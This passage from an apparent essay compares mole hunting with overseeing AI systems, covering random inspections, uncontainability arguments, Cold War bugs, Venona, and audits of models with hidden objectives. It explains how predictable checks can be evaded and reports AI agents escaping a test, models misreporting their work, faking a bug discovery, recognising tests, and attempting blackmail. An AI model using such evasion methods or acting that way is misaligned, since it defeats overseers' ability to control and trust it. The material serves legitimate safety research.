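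Hiders therefore did worse than they needed to against seekers who were presumably no cleverer, because both groups thought of the same inconspicuous place. The pattern also appeared in three other versions of the game with a prize, where the published choices imply that seekers would have found it 28% to 32% of the time. In two further versions, the shared habit hurt the seekers, who would have hit a hidden mine they wanted to avoid about 27% of the time.

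Level-k reasoning can explain why seekers chose the central A more often than hiders did. Level-1 hiders choose it, and so do level-2 seekers. If enough people reason at levels 2 and 3, seekers will choose it more often overall. Rubinstein and Tversky had thought their subjects were hardly reasoning strategically at all.

The level-k explanation is still disputed. Wolff (2017), in *On the Salience-Based Level-k Model*, ran four experiments to measure which boxes people find noticeable, and found that the model no longer explained people's choices when it used these measurements. Other critics argued that the model doesn't carry over to different games, and Crawford (2018) responded to them in *"Fatal Attraction" and Level-k Thinking in Games with Non-neutral Frames*. The seekers' advantage comes directly from the choices people made, so it doesn't depend on who is right about the model.

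These figures give a rough idea of how much the seeker could lose without parity. A hider who knew the seekers' habits would always use the last box, where they would find the prize only 11% of the time. A seeker who knew the hiders' habits would always open the central A and win 40% of the time. An AI system that had learned where people tend to look could be in the same position as that hider. Or it might have absorbed human habits from its training data and hide where people would, in which case the seekers would keep some of their advantage.

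A seeker who fears that the hider can predict him can choose a box at random, with an equal chance for each, and win 25% of the time wherever the prize is. He gives up the seven percentage points he gained from sharing the hider's habits, but even a cleverer hider can't reduce his win rate below 25%.

### How much each further step is worth

The four-box experiments measured people's first attempts. In a longer contest each side can study the other, so reasoning ability might count for more. Harmen de Weerd, Rineke Verbrugge and Bart Verheij tested this with simulated players in *How Much Does It Help to Know What She Knows You Know?* (2013). A zero-order player predicted its opponent only from the opponent's past moves. A first-order player also allowed for the opponent predicting its own moves, a second-order player allowed for a first-order opponent, and so on. The players competed repeatedly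 at four games, including rock-paper-scissors.

First-order and second-order players clearly beat opponents that reasoned less deeply, but third-order reasoning added comparatively little. This makes sense in rock-paper-scissors, because with only three moves, deeper reasoning soon repeats earlier conclusions. If I expect you to play rock, I play paper. If I expect you to foresee the paper and play scissors, I play rock. One more step takes me to scissors, and the next brings me back to paper.

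So in a small game with known moves, going from no steps of reasoning to two can matter much more than going from two to ten, and people can manage two. But the simulated players were simple programs of similar design, so we can infer little from the result about a concealer that is better at gathering data or noticing patterns in it. Such a concealer might win with very shallow reasoning, by spotting that a hunter rarely checks the same place twice in a row.

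### Checks that nobody can out-think

In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a minimax strategy makes a player's worst possible result as good as it can be. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that both players have such a strategy in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of moves, provided that they may choose at random. Choosing among the four boxes with equal probability is a minimax strategy for both the hider and the seeker.

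The same idea works for inspections. Suppose a concealer must act on one of ten nights and the hunter has time to check two. If the hunter draws the two nights at random and keeps them secret, the concealer faces a 20% chance of detection whichever night he picks. Modeling the hunter's psychology or thinking forty steps ahead doesn't lower that chance.

If the concealer acts in another ten-night period and the hunter makes a fresh draw, he again has an 80% chance of escaping. His chance of escaping all ten times in ten such periods is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the hunter has about an 89% chance of catching him at least once. The table shows how this changes with the share of nights the hunter checks.

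| Share of nights checked | 1 act | 5 acts | 10 acts | 20 acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Random checks are good at catching a concealer who has to act often, as most moles did, but poor at stopping one who needs to act only once. To have a 95% chance of catching him, the hunter would have to check 19 nights in 20. Intelligence can still help the concealer find a plan that needs fewer acts.

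All of this protection disappears if the concealer can predict the checks. If he knows that the hunter always comes on Mondays and Thursdays, he can act on other nights with no chance of detection, however often he acts. A partial pattern also helps him. Suppose the hunter picks two nights at random from each ten-night period, but the concealer notices each check as it happens and is free not to act. He can wait until the hunter has used both checks and then act without risk. This gives him at least one safe night in the 80% of periods when the tenth night has no check, and in the other periods he does nothing. The hunter can prevent this by making a separate random draw each evening, with a 20% chance of a check. Some periods will then have four checks and others none, but the concealer can't use past checks to predict the next one.

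People are bad at producing random sequences in their heads because they tend to avoid repetition and alternate too often. A die or a coin produces them better than a clever investigator who is trying to be unpredictable.

### How much memory it takes to exploit a pattern

A hunter might make one long random list of checks and reuse it. Whether a concealer can exploit this depends on how much he can remember. Elchanan Ben-Porath studied this question in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1993), where the players are automata, simple machines with a fixed number of internal states. Each state determines the machine's next move, and the opponent's reply determines which state comes next. A machine with more states can keep track of more of the game.

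Ben-Porath proved that in a long repeated zero-sum game between finite-state machines, the larger machine gains a lasting advantage only if its number of states grows exponentially with the smaller machine's. If it grows more slowly, the larger machine's average winnings approach what it would get if both sides played minimax. Even a million times as many states therefore gives no lasting advantage once both machines are large enough.

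For example, a hunter checks one of two offices each night, and the concealer tries to use the other. The hunter tosses a coin 1,000 times, writes down the results and follows the list repeatedly. From any one state in which the concealer's machine might begin a round of the list, it has only about a 1 in 7 billion chance of avoiding the hunter on at least 600 of the 1,000 nights. The machine can use earlier rounds to find its best starting state, but if it has only a million states, the chance that any of them would do so well is at most about 1 in 7,000. It would need billions of states to have a good chance, or several billion billion if the hunter doubled the list to 2,000 nights.

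This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the theorem measures a memory by its number of possible states, not by how much it can store. A memory that can store 1,000 yes-or-no answers has 2 to the power of 1,000 possible states. A concealer with a notebook could therefore write down where the hunter went for the first 1,000 nights and predict every check after that. This would take patience but no great intelligence, and any modern computer has far more memory than the notebook. The theorem protects a hunter only against an opponent who cannot keep such a record.

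Hunters should therefore not reuse their lists. If they toss the coin again each night, even a complete record of past checks gives the concealer no advantage.

### When the guarantee holds

The hunter must first know the possible moves. The 20% figure applies only if the concealer has to act on one of the ten nights. If he has found a way to act during the day, the hunter can check every night and still not catch him.

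The draw must also be unpredictable to the concealer. Philby and Hanssen could read their own services' files, and a mole with that kind of access might look up the schedule. An AI system might also read the schedule if the overseer stored it on a computer the system could reach, or work it out if the overseer used a program whose "random" numbers the system could reproduce. Where a reliable record exists, the overseer can avoid the problem by choosing what to inspect after the event, so there is no schedule to steal. The FBI's case system had recorded Hanssen's searches for his own name, and reviewing a random sample of searches every month would have given the bureau a fair chance of finding one. Hanssen could have reduced the risk only by searching less often or tampering with the record.

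The hunter must also recognise the act when he sees it. An agent searching the FBI's files for his own home address is easy to recognise as suspicious, but many other acts are not. If the hunter checks 20% of nights but would notice only half of the acts he sees, his chance of catching each act falls from 20% to 10%, and his chance of catching at least one of ten acts falls from 89% to 65%. A reasoning gap can reduce the chance of recognition to zero. An overseer might pick one in five of an AI system's changes to a computer program at random and read each of them carefully. If the system can hide a flaw that the overseer is unable to see, the overseer would miss it even after reading every change.

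## Plans and abilities the hunters have not imagined

An overseer who reads every change to a program can miss a flaw despite looking in the right place. A concealer might also use a method that nobody had thought to guard against. If a much more capable system can usually find such a method, the lessons of espionage may not help much, because they come from contests in which both sides knew roughly the same tricks.

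### Cognitive uncontainability

The best-known version of this argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) calls an agent uncontainable if people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds, and so can't predict sharply what it can and can't do. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice, but only on the board. The novice can still be sure that it won't reach out and knock over the pieces.

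Noughts and crosses has at most nine moves, and anybody can learn the few rules that guarantee at least a draw. Extra intelligence is no advantage against a person who knows them. Random inspection gives the hunter a similar guarantee, as long as the concealer has to choose from moves the hunter knows about.

*Rich domain*, a companion entry on the reference site Arbital, calls a domain rich if it has too many irregular possibilities for people to search for all the best strategies, and if its known workings don't let them easily rule anything out. The entry's scale of richness runs from noughts and crosses to the real world. It ranks a real-world game of noughts and crosses above chess and Go played as pure logic, because a real player can do things that aren't in the rules. For a chess match, *real is rich* gives the examples of annoying the opponent, drugging him, bribing the referees,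 and sabotaging the cameras so that he appears to have cheated.

If this is right, it undermines the lessons drawn from espionage. A check covers the moves its designer thought of, and in a rich domain the designer will miss some. A more capable concealer can search further for those missing moves than the designer can, so a guarantee that holds for every move on the designer's list is little evidence of what the concealer will do. A long record of catching human moles wouldn't help much either, because human moles mostly chose from the same list.

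The Arbital entries are more cautious than this summary may suggest. Because "almost all" real-world problems is vague, *real is rich* says instead that people should give any superintelligence whose options are not extremely restricted at least a one-third chance of being uncontainable. This figure is a judgement, and the entry gives no calculation for it. A one-third chance would be ample reason not to treat containment as guaranteed, but it does not come close to showing that every check will fail.

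Yudkowsky also describes a stronger form, in which people wouldn't recognise the winning strategy even if they saw it. Arbital gives the example of somebody in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. He would understand a plan to run river water over the walls, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because he doesn't know the physics that makes it work. *Strong uncontainability* points out that medieval and modern people are the same species, so a gap in knowledge was enough to keep him from understanding the design. Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, goes further and emphasises the limits of human language, which raises the possibility that people couldn't understand some ideas even if somebody explained them.

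The strong form is also open to doubt, because people understand some domains well enough to know limits on what any agent could do, however intelligent. Chemistry, for example, gives us good reason to think that nobody will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. People understand human psychology much less well, so it is harder to know the limits of what a concealer could do if it can talk to its overseers.

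### Unpredictable moves and predictable results

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has tried to prove part of the argument. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), he supposes that a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so the supposition must be false. He repeats the proof in *On Controllability of AI* (2020).

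The step from predicting decisions to being equally intelligent is doubtful. An overseer might predict what a system will do by running a copy of it in the same situation, without being as intelligent as the system, though this would work only if the copy couldn't tell its situation from the real one. The proof also shows at most that nobody can predict every decision, and a hunter rarely needs to. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can do better than chance. He concludes that perfectly safe AI is impossible but people can make AI safer.

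He also cites Rice's theorem, which establishes that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it has some non-trivial behaviour. But the theorem applies regardless of how intelligent a program is, and it doesn't rule out settling the question for a particular program, so it adds little to an argument about the size of the gap between mole and hunter.

Yudkowsky thinks greater intelligence makes moves harder to predict but results easier to predict. A beginner can't guess a grandmaster's next move, but he can be confident that he will lose. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, apply this to humanity in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they consider it easy to predict that people would by default lose control of superhuman AI. The *Book review*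 on the blog I'd Rather Be Writing says they compare such predictions to knowing that an ice cube will melt in hot water, even though nobody can predict the path of each molecule. The sixth chapter is called "We'd Lose", and the *Resources for Chapter 6* on the book's website call trying to counter or contain a superintelligent AI "a dicey affair".

The chess comparison depends on both sides starting with equal pieces. A grandmaster who gives up his queen can lose to a decent club player. Overseers start with large advantages, since they control the hardware and decide what a system can reach. How large a lead in ability would cancel those advantages is an empirical question. Anyone who uses the analogy with ice assumes an answer to it, though people have seen ice melt many times and have no comparable experience of superhuman systems.

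Espionage offers smaller examples of methods the hunters had not imagined. In Cold War Moscow, Soviet engineers twice hid listening devices of a kind that American searchers weren't looking for. The Soviets were ahead in one narrow technical field but weren't generally more intelligent than the Americans, so these cases show what an unimagined method can do by itself.

### The Great Seal device

In August 1945, Soviet schoolchildren gave the American ambassador in Moscow a wooden carving of the Great Seal of the United States, which later hung in the library of his residence. The listening device hidden inside it had no battery or wires. *The Great Seal Bug* (Reuvers and Simons, 2015) attributes the design to Léon Theremin, inventor of the musical instrument that bears his name.

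The device was a small metal cylinder with an antenna and a thin membrane at one end. When the Soviets wanted to listen, they aimed a strong radio beam at it from outside the building, and the cylinder sent part of the beam back. Voices in the room made the membrane vibrate, which varied the returning signal. A receiver could turn those variations into speech. When the Soviets switched off the beam, the device gave off no signal for a search team to detect.

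Histories usually count six or seven years between the gift and the discovery in September 1952. But *"The Thing" and I*, an article from the US National Security Agency, reports an estimate that the Soviets installed the device only in 1949. The carving also contained a larger hollow than the device needed, and the FBI (1952) thought this had probably held an earlier device. If so, the Soviets used and removed that one without anyone finding it.

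The first warning came from radio operators at the embassy, who for more than a year occasionally heard their colleagues' voices on their receivers. In 1951 American technicians took the ambassador's office apart and found nothing. Joseph Bezjian, a State Department security technician, believed the Soviets had removed their devices before the previous search team arrived, so he moved into the residence as a house guest and had his equipment brought in secretly. While the ambassador dictated a fake classified memo, Bezjian followed the signal to the carving.

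He didn't have to work out how the device worked first, because he needed only a receiver and a reason for the Soviets to listen. The FBI's laboratory recognised the principle when it examined the device, and an engineer at the American company RCA had applied for a patent on it in 1941. The British had suspected some kind of resonance device the year before this one was found, after an engineer noticed strong radio signals, and Reuvers and Simons say the British were experimenting with something similar themselves. Peter Wright, a British scientist who later joined MI5, claimed that the Americans were baffled and that he needed ten weeks to work it out, but the official American reports suggest otherwise.

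The Naval Research Laboratory quickly built equipment to find more devices of the same type, but the FBI warned that this gave no assurance against other types. It described how hard it was to counter listening devices "without knowing the devices against which we are seeking protection", which is close to Yudkowsky's point. As a partial answer, it suggested that officials could hold sensitive conversations inside a portable enclosure with walls of heavy cloth or acoustic tile, lined with metal foil. The walls would muffle sound and the foil would block radio waves, so the enclosure would hamper many kinds of device, including some that nobody had invented.

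### The GUNMAN typewriters

The Soviets' next advance was to capture typing instead of speech. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), the NSA's history of the case, describes how they bugged IBM Selectric typewriters at the Moscow embassy and the consulate in Leningrad. A Selectric prints with a metal ball that turns and tilts to bring the right letter to the paper, and small metal arms control its movement. The Soviets replaced some of these arms with arms that had magnetic tips. Sensors inside a hollow metal bar picked up the magnets' movements, which differed from letter to letter. The device stored up to eight characters at a time and sent them to a listening post in a very short radio burst.

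These bugs went unnoticed for about eight years. The first bugged typewriter was sent to Moscow in October 1976, and the Soviets produced five versions of the device. The bugs transmitted in bursts, and the Soviets chose radio frequencies close to those of local television stations, which hid the bursts from American analysers. They could also turn the bugs off by remote control during an inspection. The design filtered out the signals that one American detector was built to pick up, so the Soviets evidently knew how the Americans searched.

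The Americans had clues. In 1978 inspectors found an antenna in an embassy chimney but never worked out what it was for. A technician checked the typewriters that year and missed the bugs, which then ran on batteries, because he assumed that any bug would draw on the machine's power supply and X-rayed only the parts connected with it. The Soviets also forbade their own staff to type classified material on electric typewriters, which might have suggested that they knew such machines could be bugged.

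The warning came from an ally, identified by Crypto Museum as France, which had found a bug in a teleprinter at its Moscow embassy in January 1983. The NSA learned of this in August and sent people to look at it. They concluded that the Soviets were unlikely to go to such trouble to bug a Western ally and leave the Americans alone. In February 1984 President Reagan approved Project GUNMAN, a plan to replace the US embassy's electronic equipment and search the old machines in the United States.

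The NSA shipped back about 11 tons of equipment, and about 25 people inspected it, X-raying each item and comparing the image with a known standard. Many expected to find something in the cipher machines. On the evening of 23 July, a technician working alone noticed an extra coil on a typewriter's power switch. He X-rayed the rest of the machine and saw the circuits in the bar. The next morning his colleagues argued about whether it was a bug, because some typewriters had memory that could explain extra circuits. Searchers eventually found 16 bugged machines.

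The technician said he had no special talent and had been lucky. He noticed a part that shouldn't have been there, and he didn't need to imagine a typewriter that could transmit its own keystrokes to do that. NSA engineers later learned how the device worked by taking it apart next to a clean machine. One component used a type of memory they had never seen, but they still understood what it did.

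Both cases support the weaker form of Yudkowsky's argument. In each, the Soviets used a bug the searchers hadn't thought of, and a narrow technical lead kept it hidden for years. A concealer with a broad lead would presumably do better. But the Americans understood both devices once they examined them, unlike the medieval householder looking at a sketch of an air conditioner. The cases therefore can't show how hunters would fare against a method they couldn't understand even after examining it.

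### Uneven abilities

A system far ahead of people in one field may be behind them in another. *Strong uncontainability* notes that an agent could be uncontainable in some domains and not in others. According to Arbital, an AI may also surprise people while being less capable overall, if it searches for solutions where people seldom look. Overseers therefore shouldn't take a surprising plan as proof that the AI is more capable than they are overall.

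Current models are uneven in this way. Chess and Go programs have been far better than human players for years, and language models write much faster than their overseers can read and are more persuasive in text than champion debaters. But in the 2025 comparison, people were better than the best model at recognising tests, and models that noticed a test often misjudged its purpose. These measurements cover only a few tasks and will soon be out of date, but the models measured were not ahead of their overseers in everything that concealment requires.

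Uneven abilities help the hunter if a plan needs several of them. Suppose a plan has four stages, and the system has a 99% chance of escaping notice at each of the first three but only a 50% chance at the fourth. Its chance of escaping notice throughout is about 49%, and perfecting the first three stages would raise this only to 50%. The Soviet engineers were in a similar position in 1951. Their device defeated physical searches, but they couldn't stop an embassy employee from picking up its signal on his radio.

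But the concealer chooses the plan, so if it knows where it is weak, it can look for a plan that doesn't depend on that ability. In a domain with many possible plans, there may well be one. The hunter benefits only from weaknesses that every workable plan exposes, or that the concealer doesn't know it has.

Overseers may also be unaware of a model's strengths. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI trained to generate text but which developed many abilities its trainers hadn't predicted. Redwood Research's *What's worse, spies or schemers?* points out that a spy's abilities are at least known to be human, whereas an AI system may have superhuman ones that nobody has discovered. In July 2026, AI agents broke out of a controlled test through a route its designers had evidently failed to close, and compromised Hugging Face's systems. Overseers' lists of what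 AI systems might do are therefore already incomplete, well before any general loss of parity.

### Traces and institutions

A plan the hunters did not foresee can still leave traces. The Moscow devices used radio waves to send information out of a building. They also had to be hidden somewhere, which left physical signs such as a hollow in the wood or an extra coil. A more ingenious device would have left fainter traces, but the known laws of physics make it hard to leave none. An AI system that copies itself or sends out data also has to use some hardware and some connection.

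The difficulty is recognising what a trace means. The antenna in the chimney was large, durable evidence, yet it sat in the records for six years. The CIA knew early on from the arrests in Moscow that something was wrong, but Ames wasn't arrested until more than eight years later. A more capable concealer could also make sure its traces had mundane explanations. Traces therefore weaken the claim that hunters would be helpless, but they don't show that hunters would recognise them in time.

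Another reply is that the concealer faces an institution, which can know and do more than any of its members. Finding the typewriter bugs, for example, took a French search, the NSA's collection of standard X-rays, and a technician who happened to be looking carefully that evening. If each of 25 inspectors independently has a 4% chance of noticing something odd, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will.

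Adding inspectors doesn't help if they all share a blind spot. If nobody thinks of looking inside typewriters, 25 inspectors are no better than one. Institutions also fail to use what their members know. Relations between the NSA and the State Department were so poor that the NSA's director didn't want to take the plan to the State Department. The State Department had also routinely destroyed old records, so the FBI could never establish who had used the bugged typewriters. An AI developer may also run thousands of copies of a model, in which case the side hiding something has many minds too.

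*Strong uncontainability* raises a harder objection: all the people of the tenth century together could not have anticipated the twentieth. Adding more of them to a committee would not have helped it foresee the air conditioner. An institution can compensate for members who are inattentive or don't know one another's work, but it can't supply an idea that none of them is able to have.

### How long the lessons might last

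Even if the argument is right about superintelligence, lessons from espionage could still apply while AI systems are roughly as capable as the people overseeing them. Methods that work during that period could help people prepare for the next one.

The value of this depends on how long the period lasts. The *Superintelligence FAQ* describes a slow scenario in which AI systems reach average human ability around 2070 and some people remain more intelligent than the systems for another fifty years. People could use those years to repeatedly test the systems and to build institutions. Progress since the FAQ appeared has been much faster than that scenario assumed. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts accelerating change that would leave little time for long deliberation or slow trial and error.

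Mole hunting has mostly been slow trial and error. The NSA needed 11 months to find the first typewriter bug, even with a strong hint from the French discovery and the president's support. Montes spied for more than 16 years. Overseers can test software much faster than investigators can follow a person, but people still need time to rewrite procedures and train staff. If AI systems stay at roughly human level for only a year or two, an agency that starts adapting its methods when those systems arrive may finish after the methods have stopped working.

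Parity also won't end for every ability at once. A model may become better than its overseers at finding software flaws while it is still worse than they are at guessing what the other side suspects. Overseers would have to track each ability separately, and a scheming model would have a reason to underperform on the tests that mattered. Even if it didn't, the tests might not match real conditions. Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares the problem to landing on Mars, where engineers can only approximate the real conditions until the craft enters the atmosphere. If overseers keep using a parity-based check until a test shows that a model can beat it, they have probably kept it too long.

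## Evidence that does not depend on out-thinking the suspect

A suspect can choose his words in an interview and decide what to keep in his house, but he has little control over records that other people make and keep, such as the KGB's file on Hanssen or the bank records of Ames's deposits. Hunters who obtain such records don't have to match the suspect's intelligence, because he isn't choosing what they see. They do have to understand the records and be sure he hasn't tampered with them.

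### Venona

Venona was an American project, which Britain later joined, to read Soviet intelligence telegrams from the 1940s. The US Army started it in 1943.

Soviet clerks enciphered each telegram in two stages. They replaced words with numbers from a codebook, then added random numbers from a pad that only the recipient also had. If clerks never use the same page of a pad twice, even unlimited intelligence can't break the cipher, because without the pad every message of the right length is equally possible. But in early 1942 the Soviet office that made the pads printed tens of thousands of pages twice, perhaps because of wartime pressure, and clerks in different places used the duplicates.

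Suppose the codebook turns one word into 31 and another into 20, and two clerks both add the random number 86 without carrying digits. Their telegrams contain 17 and 06. Neither number reveals anything by itself, but subtracting one from the other removes the random number, since 17 minus 06 is 11, and so is 31 minus 20. A codebreaker who finds many such pairs can use them to work out the codebook.

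This took years. In December 1946 the linguist Meredith Gardner read part of a two-year-old telegram that listed scientists working on the atomic bomb. Codebreakers on the project eventually read nearly 3,000 telegrams, many only in part. The telegrams led investigators to Julius Rosenberg, to Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had given Moscow details of the bomb, and to Donald Maclean, the British diplomat whom Philby arranged to warn.

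Maclean's own tradecraft made little difference. His handlers mentioned in a telegram that the agent codenamed Homer had travelled from Washington to New York, where his pregnant wife was staying, which matched Maclean. The telegram's cipher should have been unbreakable, but a printing error made it possible to read.

Learning about the project didn't help Moscow much either. William Weisband, who worked alongside the codebreakers, told the Soviets about it in the late 1940s, and Philby saw some of its results from 1949. The Soviets could warn their agents and stop reusing pages, but the Americans already had copies of the old telegrams.

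After breaking the codebook, the hunters still needed skill to find the person behind each cover name. The historians John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr counted 349 people in the United States whose secret ties to Soviet intelligence appear in the telegrams, but could give real names for only 171. Coverage also depended on luck. The codebreakers read about half of the Soviet security service's telegrams from 1944 and under 2% of those from 1945, so even a clumsy spy was safe from them if the spy's handlers used key pages that had not been duplicated. A spy whom the codebreakers identified might still go free. The FBI questioned the physicist Theodore Hall in 1951, but he admitted nothing, and the government never charged him because it didn't want to reveal the telegrams in court.

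### One detective among 10,000 players

A party game called Mafia lets us calculate the value of an independent source. Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008), in *Mafia*, analysed a version in which a hidden group called the mafia know one another, while each of the other players, called citizens, knows only their own role. Each day all the players vote to remove someone and then learn which side that person was on. Each night the mafia removes a citizen. The citizens win if they remove the whole mafia while at least one citizen is left.

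The citizens' best strategy is to ignore what anyone says and choose whom to remove at random. They can't do better, because mafia members can behave exactly as citizens would until they have a majority. Being brilliant therefore doesn't help citizens gain anything from discussion or help the mafia avoid random selection.

The mafia has an advantage because its members are never removed at night. They face only about half the average player's risk of removal, so their number shrinks in proportion to the square root of the total number of players. When 10,000 players have fallen to 100, or 1% of the original number, about 10% of the mafia typically remains. In simulations by Braverman and colleagues, the mafia had an even chance of winning when its size was about 0.643 times the square root of the number of players. For 10,000 players, that is 64 people, or fewer than 1 in 150.

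They then added one detective, who secretly learns one player's true side in each round. With a detective, the mafia needs a fixed share of the players to have a comparable chance of winning. If the game grew from 10,000 players to a million, the number of mafia members needed to break even would grow only tenfold without a detective, from 64 to 643, but about a hundredfold with one.

Braverman and colleagues don't work out the fixed share, but their method gives a rough minimum for the citizens' chances. Against a mafia of 64, the detective investigates players at random for 800 rounds, which he has an 84% chance of surviving. By then he has identified about 670 living citizens, and about 59 of the mafia remain. He sends these citizens an encrypted list of their names and asks everyone to vote him out, since his removal will prove that he was the detective. The citizens on the list then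 vote as a bloc against people who aren't on it. The citizens lose from this position at most 18% of the time, so overall they win at least 69% of games, up from half without a detective. A mafia of 200 would very probably win without a detective, but with one the citizens have at least about a 47% chance.

The detective therefore helps most by clearing innocent people. He is unlikely to live long enough to check more than half the mafia, and the other half could still win. But the citizens he clears can trust one another and coordinate in secret, as the mafia does. Mole hunters usually drop a lead once they clear the suspect, but perhaps they should make more use of the people they clear.

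These percentages are minimums because, as Brand (2026) notes in *How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)*, nobody has proved that the detective strategies are the best available. Braverman and colleagues conjectured that if the uninformed side acts in only a fraction of the rounds, the break-even size of the mafia is roughly the number of players raised to the power of that fraction. *A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games* (2008) reports a proof. If the citizens voted in only one round in four, the break-even size in a game of 10,000 players would be around ten.

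The game is easier for hunters than a real investigation, because an agency can't dismiss staff at random until the moles are gone. The game's detective is never wrong, and the mafia can't influence what he learns. A polygraph examiner has neither advantage, so the question for AI is how close any source of evidence comes to the detective on both counts.

### The auditing game

An AI system that developed its aims in training has no handlers to send telegrams about it, but its developer can keep the documents it learned from, log what it does and examine its internal computations. The developer can also copy the system, change one thing and run it again.

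In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested how much some of this access helps. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and gave four teams of researchers up to three days to find it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how this training worked in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model first learned from invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training. The study supposedly found that all reward models share 52 biases, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

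Three teams had the training data and the model's weights (the numbers that define it), and all three found the objective. They searched the data, tried to elicit behavior that would reveal the objective, and used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into separate features people can label. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

One team's failure is weak evidence about what conversation can achieve. Still, the training data was the closest equivalent to the KGB's file on Hanssen, because the model could neither see what the teams were reading nor alter it. But the teams knew there was something to find, and they were investigating a model less capable than themselves. A hidden objective might also not come from any particular document, in which case the overseers would have to find it in the model itself.

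### Turning internal activity into words

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) translates them into prose. One copy of the model writes a short description of an activation, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction, on the theory that these probably capture what the activation contained.

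Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case where such descriptions led to hard evidence. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had classified the user early on as a non-native English speaker. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated question with an answer left in the original language, then found such examples in the data.

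The earlier case of Mythos Preview cheating on a training task also came from this tool. The model was told not to use macros (shortcuts that run a series of commands), but it used one and added a line to its program saying it hadn't. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model meant the line to mislead whoever graded the task, an intention it never mentioned in its written output.

They also looked for signs in Opus 4.6's activations of suspicion that it was being tested. For each transcript, they translated activations from 50 random points in the model's response into text and counted the transcript if any description mentioned a test. Such signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model's output never expressed suspicion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports rates of 16% on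 a test of destructive behaviour while coding and 26% on a standard set of programming problems, compared with under 1% in real conversations.

Nobody can check these figures against what the model actually believed. But the results were what one would expect if the tool works. The rate fell or stayed the same when the researchers made test questions more realistic, and it rose when they artificially strengthened the model's internal signal for being tested. On the blackmail test, the tool did worse than reading the model's answers, apparently because 50 random points in a long response easily miss the few sentences that express suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only to compare one test with another.

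Anthropic also replayed the auditing game with an AI auditor in place of the human teams. It reports that the auditor found the hidden objective 12% to 15% of the time when it had an NLA but no training data, and less than 3% of the time with other interpretability tools. This is a real improvement, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time against a fairly weak model with a deliberately planted objective.

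The auditor did better with access to documents. When it could search the texts from the first stage of training, it found the invented Oxford study almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing. It did worse when it could search all the training data, because it assumed that the problem came from the later stages and mostly searched there. The FBI made a similar mistake when it looked for Hanssen at the CIA.

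### Reading the words a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, a tool that needs less compute. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the lens calculates which pattern of internal activity makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later. It can then list the words that any given internal activity most disposes the model to say, even if the model never says them.

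In one audit, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a program, so it decided to insert one and report it as a discovery. The word "panic" appeared on the list as the model changed course, followed by "fake" before it had written anything that sounded deceptive. In the model from the auditing game, "reward" and "bias" appeared even when it was asked to multiply 17 by 23. Neither word ever appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective.

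Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model with the near-zero blackmail rate. They ran the model 180 times on versions of the blackmail scenario. It never blackmailed anyone, but in 71% of runs its output described the scenario as a test. They then ran it another 180 times while suppressing its internal signals for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". Its output mentioned a test in only 3% of these runs, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 (7%).

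The model's good behaviour had therefore depended partly on recognising the test, though it still refused in 93% of the altered runs. Suppressing about 30 signals may also have affected its judgement in other ways, so the 7% of runs in which it didn't refuse can't be used to estimate its behaviour in real use. Still, mole hunters have no similar method, and the CIA couldn't remove Ames's knowledge that he was taking a polygraph and then test him again.

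### Who interprets the reading

A list of words shows which concepts are active but not how they fit together. Just before Sonnet 4.5 replied in the blackmail scenario, its list included "leverage", "threatening" and "murder". An overseer might reasonably have concluded that it was about to commit blackmail, but it never did so without the suppression. The list would look the same whether the model was considering a threat or recognising that the scene invited one. Angleton's staff also had many striking facts about Nosenko without establishing how they fit together. Researchers knew to look for "reward" and "bias" because colleagues had planted the objective, and they might have overlooked those words in a model they knew nothing about.

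NLA descriptions are easier to read but may be wrong. They often make false statements about the text the model is processing, such as quoting a phrase that isn't there, and more training doesn't make this less frequent. Overseers can catch these errors by checking the text, but they can't check claims about the model's thinking that way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims recurring across neighbouring words were more often true. They therefore treat the descriptions as leads to confirm by other means, as the security officer treated his colleague's suspicion of Montes.

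NLAs also produce more text than people can read. An NLA writes about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for every token it examines, so it would write about five million tokens to describe a 10,000-token transcript. Another AI system therefore has to do most of the reading, and the overseers have to trust that system.

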